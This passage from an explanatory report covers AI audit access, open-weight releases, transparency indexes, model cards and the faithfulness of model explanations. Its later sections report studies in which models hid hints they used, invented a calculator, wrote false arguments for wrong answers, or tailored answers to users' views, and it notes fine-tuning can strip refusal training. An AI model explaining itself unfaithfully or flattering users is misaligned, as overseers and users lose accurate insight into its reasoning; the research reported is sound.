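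Raji and colleagues admit that the auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that the audit can turn into reputation management. They also leave open how similar the error rates for different groups must be before a product passes. In Bovens's terms, the forum is the company's own management, which may also have set the launch date. Outsiders probably gain most from the audit's records, provided they can demand to see them.

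### What each kind of access allows

How much an outside auditor can find out depends on what the developer hands over. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Run test sets; search for prompts that cause failures | Proof that no other failures exist; separate tests of the model and its filters |
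| Grey-box: also some internal numbers, such as token probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide the search for failures | Fine-tuning and most study of the internal computation |
| White-box: the whole model, including its parameters | Use gradients to find failures; study the internal computation; fine-tune the model | The developer's data, methods and earlier test results |
| Outside-the-box: documents, code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Trace a fault to a dataset or a decision; judge how the developer responded to its own findings | The model's actual behaviour, unless the auditor can also run it |

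An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but she can't rule out failures she hasn't found. Suppose she runs the letter tool on 1,000 randomly chosen patients who take blood thinners, and every draft mentions the drug. If the tool omitted it 0.3% of the time, this result would still occur in about 5% of such tests (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). She can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but at a rate just under that, the tool would still omit the drug from almost 3,000 letters in a million. The calculation assumes that future patients resemble the sample and that nobody is trying to make the tool fail. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

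Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show what white-box access adds. An auditor may worry that a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to the two groups, but a good result covers only the examples she tried. With white-box access, she can record the model's internal activity and train a simple program to predict the user's politics from it. If the program can't, the internal activity probably doesn't encode the user's politics, so the model can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence, although a better program might still find the difference.

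White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but several studies have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo this training almost entirely. An auditor who fine-tunes the model in this way learns what it could do for someone who stole it.

An outside auditor needs documents and conversations with staff to answer questions about the developer's conduct. Internal test results show what the developer knew before launch. If she learns that a narrow group rated the model's outputs during training, she knows which biases to look for. The engineers' code and settings also save her time, since it can take weeks to find settings that work for fine-tuning.

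*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how a product behaves in practice, work for any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks rival white-box ones, particularly against language models. The two positions are easy to reconcile, since both require more than documents for an audit.

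Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is plausible if the only question is how often a letter tool makes errors, because the source code doesn't contain what a network has learned, but it is a poor answer for someone who wants to know why the errors occur or whether the developer knew about them.

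Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, extend the idea from models to whole companies and propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess one system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. The fourth would rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit from more audits, which makes their admission that the upper levels are not yet feasible more convincing.

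### Open weights and full openness

People who don't trust an appointed auditor may prefer developers to give everyone access. Many developers call their models open, but most mean only that anyone can download the weights (the model's parameters). With the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and study its internal computation. To see what the model learned from, they also need the training data. The training code shows how the developer turned that data into a model, and the data recipe explains where the texts came from, how the developer filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them.

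The Allen Institute for AI released all of these with its latest OLMo models, along with training logs and copies of the models from intermediate stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows why nobody could work out the training recipe from the dataset alone. The pool of cleaned pretraining text contains 9 trillion tokens, but the team trained the models on a mix of about 6 trillion, in which some texts can appear more than once.

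Undisclosed training data can also undermine research on open-weight models. Researchers often train such a model further with reinforcement learning and measure the improvement on a benchmark, but without knowing the earlier training data, they can't tell whether the model had already seen the benchmark's questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which spurious rewards improved scores as much as correct ones, which they attribute to this kind of contamination. Because they had all the earlier training data, they were able to check their own reinforcement-learning problems against it and remove the overlaps.

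Full openness hasn't made OLMo a weak model for its size. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with 95.4% for Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size. On difficult science questions it scored 57.5%, below Qwen 3's 67.3%. Training its immediate predecessor took 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips and cost about $2.75 million, so few outsiders could afford to repeat the training even with complete instructions.

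Switzerland has a fully open public model, Apertus, which was part of the Swiss AI Initiative and had a grant from the national supercomputing centre (*Apertus*, 2025). Such releases are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The OSI's definition for AI isn't especially strict. Developers can meet it without sharing their full training datasets, as Mozilla noted in a post about it.

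In its report, Mozilla also praises the Swiss consortium for releasing Apertus's weights, data and training code. Either Apertus wasn't one of the sixteen, or Mozilla thinks its data release falls short of a full recipe. The count covers prominent releases, so it doesn't show that full openness is impossible. But the four most capable models in Mozilla's September ranking were all closed, so a buyer who wants the best performance can't also insist on openness.

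Licences add to the confusion. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that this doesn't mean they meet its definition of open source AI. Other developers restrict commercial use. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, has a modified licence with an exception based on revenue, according to Tech.eu.

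Even a fully open model would leave the Groningen tool's prompt hidden, because the prompt is part of Epic's product. An open model would also not entitle anyone to question the developer's staff.

### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training method or dataset. The company cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Brundage and colleagues want far more scrutiny than developers now accept, but they agree that many details are legitimately confidential. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also resist deeper access because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

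A model's architecture, training method and data mix are trade secrets because knowing them could save a rival a lot of money. A rival couldn't use an error rate of 12% on translated letters to build anything. The supplier might lose a sale by publishing that figure, but the buyer needs it because it could change the decision to buy. Epic's prompt is a harder case because its exact wording may be worth protecting, but Epic could list the kinds of detail the prompt excludes without revealing the wording.

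Copyright is a good reason not to republish the books and articles in a training set, because the developer may have no right to distribute copies. It is a weaker reason to hide the names of the sources, because authors need those names to find out whether a developer used their work. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that the legality of training on copyrighted work was still disputed. Hiding the sources lets a developer avoid a real legal risk by making it harder for anyone to test whether its training was lawful.

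Protecting personal information is a better reason to keep a dataset private, but doing so also prevents outsiders from checking it for harmful material. Researchers have found hateful and child-abuse-related material in widely used training datasets only because they could search them.

Security is a convincing reason to withhold the parameters of a very capable model. The developer can't take them back after release, and attackers can fine-tune away the safety training. But secrecy is only a partial defence. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

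The argument for withholding information to prevent misuse is much older than AI. Ananny and Crawford recall that Leonardo da Vinci kept the details of his submarine designs to himself because he feared that people would use them to commit murder under water. A developer can give the same reason for withholding a working cyberattack that its model produced in a test, or the exact rules of a safety filter, but not for withholding the test result. For example, OpenAI told the public that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which isn't enough information for anyone to break into a computer.

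Test questions are an exception, because keeping them private can make published results more trustworthy. The corrected scores for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, were based on semi-private puzzles.

### Showing it only to an auditor or regulator

Developers could show much of this information to an auditor or regulator without publishing it. Ananny and Crawford warn against treating complete secrecy and total openness as the only choices. They contrast WikiLeaks, which redacted parts of the Afghan war logs only when its journalistic partners insisted, with Edward Snowden, who let trusted journalists decide which of his documents the public needed to see.

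Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit leaks. A developer can keep the parameters on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tests through an interface, without copying the model. In one version, the auditors develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Auditors who need freer access can work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws can penalize leaks, as they do in finance. The developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

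Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator. The public would have to trust the auditor, so the arrangement helps only if the auditor is independent. Developers now usually grant auditors access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

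Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would standardise the terms of audits so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient audit. They also want a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. Because a system update can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

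The hospital would still learn little about its letters from an audit that covered only weapons and cyberattacks, so it matters who sets the scope. An auditor can also report a serious fault without having the power to make anyone fix it. Forcing a fix takes a regulator with legal authority, or customers willing to stop buying.

Casper and colleagues fear that a poor audit can do harm by falsely reassuring people and making closer scrutiny less likely. They want auditors to state in every report what access they had and which methods they used. A finding of no serious problems means much less from an auditor who could only send prompts than from one who also had the parameters, the data and the developer's own test results.

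## Whether published documents are complete and accurate

Most buyers have no auditor and must rely on what developers publish. These documents may omit an answer that a buyer such as a hospital needs, or give a wrong one. Researchers have measured omissions far more often than errors, because anyone can count blank fields, but checking an answer usually takes information that only the developer has.

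### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind well-known models. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses, and each yes earns one point. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, its tests and its release; and 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company therefore gets the same number of points for publishing its terms of use as for publishing the size of its training data.

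In April 2025, the team asked 23 companies to write reports that answered the questions for their flagship models. Seven did. The team used public documents to write reports for six other important companies. Two researchers then scored each report independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company then saw its provisional score and could object or disclose more. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

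A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. One reason is that the companies' own reports contained facts that no outsider could have found. But the companies that didn't write reports also seem to disclose less in general. They averaged 3.5 points on six questions whose answers anyone can check, such as whether the weights are available to download, while the companies that did write reports averaged 4.6.

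### Why the average fell in 2025

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same questions. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, which let companies publish previously undisclosed facts in their reports. They did so for an average of 16.6 questions each, which is good evidence that companies will disclose more if asked precise questions. Some of the points were easy to earn, though, since several companies earned points on data labour by stating that they used none.

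The scores before and after the fall in 2025 are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some questions harder. Previously, a company could earn a point for a description as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged only 21.5 points, with Midjourney and xAI sharing the lowest score of 14. Based on the published scores, the nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only five or six points, about a third of the headline drop. Some of their scores changed much more, in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.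 Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

The clearest evidence of a real decline in transparency is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Its system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and software detect misuse and when the company bans users, but the card for its later model o3 included much less about enforcement. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

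The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company declined because it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another because its team was too busy. A third thought such transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to other businesses. This reason is odd because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, this supports Arnold and colleagues' hope that buyers would push suppliers to document their services. However, Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

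The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. The models it scored, including o3 and Claude 4, have had several successors, so its scores may not apply to the documents a buyer would read today.

### What the companies leave out

Companies disclosed least about how they build their models and what happens after release. For the basic properties of their training data, they earned an average of 15% of the available points, and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 26% for computing power, 25% for data on usage and 29% for the model's impact. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its model. By contrast, companies earned 69% of the points for their rules on acceptable use, which they have to tell customers anyway and can publish without giving away secrets.

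Copyright lawsuits and competition explain some of this secrecy. Google told the index team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic answered 27 of the questions with the same statement that the information was proprietary.

Wan and colleagues reply that such pressures can't explain why IBM earned every point for resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They conclude that secrecy is largely a choice. That is probably right, but disclosure may be easier for IBM, which put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a model may have more secrets worth protecting.

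Companies publish many test results, but readers can do little to check them. Every company except Midjourney reported tests of its model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a high score reflects memorised answers.

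Some information is public but hard to find. For the six companies that didn't write reports, Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, for each company, the agent found more relevant information than the researchers on 13 questions and missed something they had found on eight. Human experts still had to discard results that only looked relevant. A hospital's purchasing department will probably overlook more than these specialists did, since they spent weeks searching.

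### How the laboratories' reports differ

The leading laboratories differ in which subjects they disclose most about. The table shows the share of available points that five of them earned in four parts of the index. The last column lists the main subjects of their later reports, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), which compared the documents for Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1.

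| Laboratory | Data acquisition | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Prominent subjects in the later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% | Risks when the model acts with software tools; studies of its internal computation; attempts to cheat on tasks |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% | Environmental footprint, fine-tuning, safeguards |
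| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% | Tests by outside organisations; biological and cyber risks; deception |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | Refusals, resistance to attacks, knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the most about risks and safeguards, and almost nothing about how they built their models. Their practices are very similar. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except the two for the terms of rewards for people who report flaws and the policy on deleting users' data.

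The companies also differ in when they publish. The index gives a point for risk tests only if the company ran them before releasing the model and published the results at release. Anthropic, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Results published a month late can still help researchers, but they are much less useful to a hospital that has already signed a contract for the model.

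A document's length is a poor guide to its completeness. Anthropic publishes very long system cards but earned no points for computing power, while IBM earned all of them by answering a standard set of questions.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models and gave xAI about 80%, although it had tied for last in Stanford's index with 14 out of 100. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the total on their own list, and three language models voted on whether each answer was detailed, superficial or absent. Stanford's index gives far more weight to resources and usage. It also scored Grok 3, while the report in the table covers Grok 4.1. xAI may have improved its documents between the two models, but the different questions could account for much of the gap. A buyer told that a company's documents are "80% complete" should therefore ask which items were scored.

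Both scores show gaps in safety information. Mamirov and colleagues' list gave each model up to four points for statements about deceptive behaviour. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for these statements, and 124 of the 200 for hallucinations. A whole run cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to repeat it every week, but would still rely on language models to judge what counts as detailed.

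### Cards for thousands of smaller models

Most models come from smaller developers, who often share them on the website Hugging Face, where visitors to a model's page see its card first. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of about 32,000 of these cards and found that developers varied widely in how fully they completed sections such as intended use, evaluation and limitations. The researchers also added detailed cards to popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that developers can benefit from writing a card, though an inaccurate card may also attract downloads.

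Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, started with almost 2.7 million models on the site in February 2026. They excluded recent models, small ones and those with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. Cards for the most downloaded tenth had a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. The popular cards also contained more code examples and more links to papers. Wu and colleagues don't claim that longer cards cause popularity. A well-funded team may produce both a better model and a better card, and a developer may expand a card once many people use the model.

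Longer model cards don't necessarily contain more about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models and found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its documentation. The developer mattered more, with many such terms in Meta's and Google's documentation and few in that of Alibaba's Qwen models. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' findings, because all 500 models were popular and a card can grow by adding code examples.

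Chae and colleagues found a card of some kind for 498 of 500 popular models, but an acceptable-use policy for only 106. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that more than 90 described the model's architecture, but only about 65 included safety evaluations, many of them superficial. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model. A hospital comparing two tools therefore can't rely on finding the same information under the same heading on both cards.

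Even long, detailed model cards often lack the results that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) looked for such cards in English among 1,000 of the most popular models and ended up with 48, for models that process text, images or sound. Of these, 14 gave no separate results for individual factors, such as age or language, and 44 gave none for combinations of factors. The error rate for translated letters with long drug lists would be a result for a combination. Nineteen of the cards didn't mention any uses to avoid.

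### An answer can be present and still be useless or wrong

Chae and colleagues counted a card as covering a safety topic if it contained at least one relevant keyword. By that measure, 183 of the 500 models had cards that covered harmful bias. But a card would count whether it reported a careful test for bias or stated that nobody had run one. Many cards only warn that the model "may generate harmful content", which is true of almost any text generator. A hospital needs to know what the developer tested, how it ran the tests and what went wrong.

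An accurate answer may describe a different version of the model from the one being scored. Stanford's index scored IBM's Granite 3.3, but the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0. The two models may behave similarly, but the quoted results don't show that they do.

A developer's documents can also contradict each other. The paper linked to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 describes an input with 80 frequency channels, while the model's configuration file specifies 128. The paper probably describes an earlier version. The paper for BLOOM, an open language model, lists a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens, but the configuration file lists 250,880. These discrepancies are easy to find because anyone can open the files, and a programmer who used the wrong figure would probably notice soon.

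Conflicts between documents about what users are permitted to do could cause more harm. Alibaba publishes a usage policy that restricts how its Qwen models can be used, but neither their cards nor their licences mention it, and most of the models come with a licence that grants broad rights to use them for any purpose. A company that reads only the card wouldn't know about the restrictions. If it did find them, it might still need a lawyer to work out whether they apply.

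The most serious errors may be those that no outsider can detect. Before Anthropic corrected it, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 made a clear, specific but false statement about training on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Readers without the training data couldn't have known it was false, and a survey that counts completed fields would have given it full credit.

Stanford's index has the same limitation. Its scorers judge whether a company has answered each question, but without access to the training run they can't check whether the answer is true. IBM's 95 points therefore measure how much it disclosed, whether or not the disclosures are accurate. On some questions, a company can earn a point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the firm that does. This is reasonable, because it tells readers whom to ask, but a high score may include such answers. None of these surveys compared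 a large sample of developers' statements with internal records, so they don't show how often the documents are false.

### Cards written by software

If developers leave fields blank because writing takes time, software might fill them in. Toma and colleagues tested two ways to do this with a language model. The first rearranges an existing card into a standard template. This worked fairly well on the 48 cards they had selected. Typically, 4.5% of the original card's facts were lost, and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced text. But 10.2% of sections needed corrections because they contained invented or misinterpreted information, most often about the documented model's intended users or ethical questions. A developer who knows that model could check these sections quickly.

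The second way is more ambitious. The software writes a new card from the model's associated paper, configuration files and other material, without the developer's card. Toma and colleagues compared the results with the originals:

| Section | Blank in the developers' 48 cards | Blank in the software's 48 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Results for individual factors | 14 | 20 |
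| Results for combinations of factors | 44 | 41 |
| Preparation of the test data | 36 | 20 |
| Preparation of the training data | 20 | 7 |

The software often found details about data preparation that were missing from the original cards. It did worse on the training datasets and the licence, perhaps because some developers had recorded these only on the card. It also added almost nothing to the results for combinations of factors. If a developer never tested translated letters with long drug lists, for example, the software has no error rate to find.

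A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards (54%) to be free of factual errors. Two models checked each section, and a third decided when they disagreed. The other 22 cards each had one to three incorrect sections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the source it cited, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% or so were unsupported guesses by the software, such as inferring from a model's name that it specialised in a particular language.

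These figures have limitations. Toma and colleagues didn't check the jury's verdicts by hand, which would have taken a lot of time and expertise. The jury was given only the files that a card cited, so it would have missed an important warning in a file that the software had ignored. And in a count of incorrect sections, a wrong training setting weighs as much as a false statement about safe use, although the false statement could matter far more to a patient.

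To learn which sources mattered, the researchers removed one type of file at a time and had the software write the card again. Removing the papers changed the cards most, while removing configuration files made little difference. The software is supposed to write "Insufficient information" when it can't find an answer, but it sometimes guesses instead. Unlike a blank field, a plausible guess doesn't show readers that information is missing.

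The software is probably less accurate than reported for the models that most need model cards. The 48 models in the test were popular and unusually well documented. Wu and colleagues found fewer links to papers among unpopular models, so the software would often have to describe such a model without its best source.

Automation may also remove the benefit Gebru and colleagues wanted most, which was getting developers to think about the questions. Software could have copied the high share of "unknown" ages into the image dataset's Data Card without anyone wondering about it.

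Software may be more useful for checking cards than for writing them. The jury found the contradictions in the documents for Whisper and BLOOM by comparing the new cards with their sources. People had apparently left those contradictions in place. A developer could run the same comparison before every release and, where figures conflict, ask the engineers which is right.

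## Whether explanations match what the model did

Readers can check a number in Whisper's paper against the model's configuration file, but no file records why a model wrote "continue aspirin" in a discharge letter. If the doctor asks, the model generates a reason. She can judge whether that reason makes medical sense, but not whether it is why the model wrote those words.

### Convincing is not the same as faithful

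*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A program trained on explanations written by people will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false explanation of how the program reached it.

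In research on hallucination, "faithful" instead describes a text that agrees with the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse the two meanings. A letter can agree with every note in the record even when the model's explanation of how it wrote the letter is wrong.

Testers have no correct explanations to compare a model's explanations against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. Testers can't use the correct answers to the task instead, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should reveal the mistake. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its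 answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted content words, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached those answers.

To test an explanation, researchers predict what a change should do if the explanation is right, then make the change and check. The test must be one the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes earlier work on methods whose explanations stayed the same after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which means those explanations can't be about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to pass every test, because all explanations simplify. They want to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

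### Deleting the words that supposedly mattered

Attribution methods score parts of the prompt by their influence on the output, so the natural test is to delete the high-scoring parts. Suppose "continue aspirin 75 mg" has a probability of 0.60 with the full record, and a method gives its highest scores to two sentences in the cardiologist's letter. Deleting them lowers the probability to 0.12. This drop of 0.48 measures comprehensiveness, or how fully the method identified the text that influenced the output. With only those two sentences in the prompt, the probability is 0.54, just 0.06 lower than with the full record, so they are nearly sufficient on their own.

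If the probability had stayed at 0.57 after the deletion, that could mean the method had chosen the wrong sentences or that another letter repeated the dose. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they don't endorse. It fails for "do not stop aspirin", where the effect of deleting "not" depends on the words around it. Deletions can also leave garbled text unlike anything in the training data, and the garbling itself may lower the probability.

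### How Claude added 36 and 59

A written explanation that describes a whole method is harder to test by deleting words. In its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic compared one such explanation with an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's internal steps. The model had correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. In the graph, one route estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get something near 92. A parallel route computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, the two routes gave 95.

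When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But they found the same two routes when they drew the graph for this conversation. They explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its training data contain many descriptions of how to carry digits. A reader would have no reason to doubt the model's description, because the method is correct and leads to the right answer.

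The same study also examined reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it calculating the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the graph suggested that it guessed. In another version, where a person had suggested an answer, the model worked backward from that answer to produce its steps. These cases show that both faithful and unfaithful reasoning occur, but there are too few graphs to estimate how often.

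### Planting a cue

Researchers can test thousands of outputs more easily by planting a cue that they know will influence some answers. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They used difficult reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard and compared near-identical prompts, only some of which contained a biasing feature. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features included an answer attributed to an expert and worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The features shifted the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. The models are now very old, but most later tests follow the same design.

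Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a note such as "a professor thinks the answer is B." In 40 cases, the answer changes to the hinted option. The model's explanation mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, so the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Some of the 40 answers might have changed without the hint, since a model can answer differently on a second attempt. Each question has four options, two of which are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If 12 answers moved to those two options, the hint can't be the reason, and about six answers seem to move to each option by chance. Six of the 40 changes to the hinted option are then probably due to chance too. If none of those six explanations mentioned the hint, the corrected share of explanations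 that mention it is 10/34, or 29%.

Anthropic's researchers have used a correction that treats all options as equally likely guesses. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a model may already have ruled some of them out. If the clue pointed to the only serious rival, chance might account for 15 of the 40 changes, and the rate would be 10/25, or 40%. METR demonstrated the problem by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice without any clue. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A researcher who had added a clue before the second attempt could have counted all 16 as undisclosed uses of it.

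### What the cue tests found

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known cue test. According to Young, it used questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks with six kinds of hint: a suggestion from someone else, an appeal to consistency, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, code from a supposed grading program, and information the model should not have had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a reliable sign of candour.

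The researchers also rewarded models in training for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A false argument is worse for a reader than an omission, because it gives her a reason to believe the answer.

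Such results matter because many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did so, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

The rates depend heavily on the hint. METR cites earlier Anthropic results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that ranged from 60% for an expert's opinion to zero for grading code. METR also found that small changes in how it presented a clue affected the outcome. Young describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that averages 25% on one set of hints could therefore score very differently on another.

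Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted disclosure better than model size did. These rates look much better than the 2025 ones, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

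Young searched for keywords suggesting that a model had acknowledged a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models suppress what they have recognised. Final answers may also omit hints because they are short, and a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered. Whatever the cause, users who see only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

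### Cues that arrive in a file

A hospital's tool retrieves notes and messages, any of which might influence its draft. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested something closer to this than a hint from a professor, using 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on topics such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted evidence of the user's preferences. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a file that a software tool returned. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

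The researchers required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the preference, because a model can note that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side without connecting the two. They also asked every question without a cue and counted an answer only if the same model had taken no firm position in that version. This makes it less likely that they counted opinions the model would have expressed anyway.

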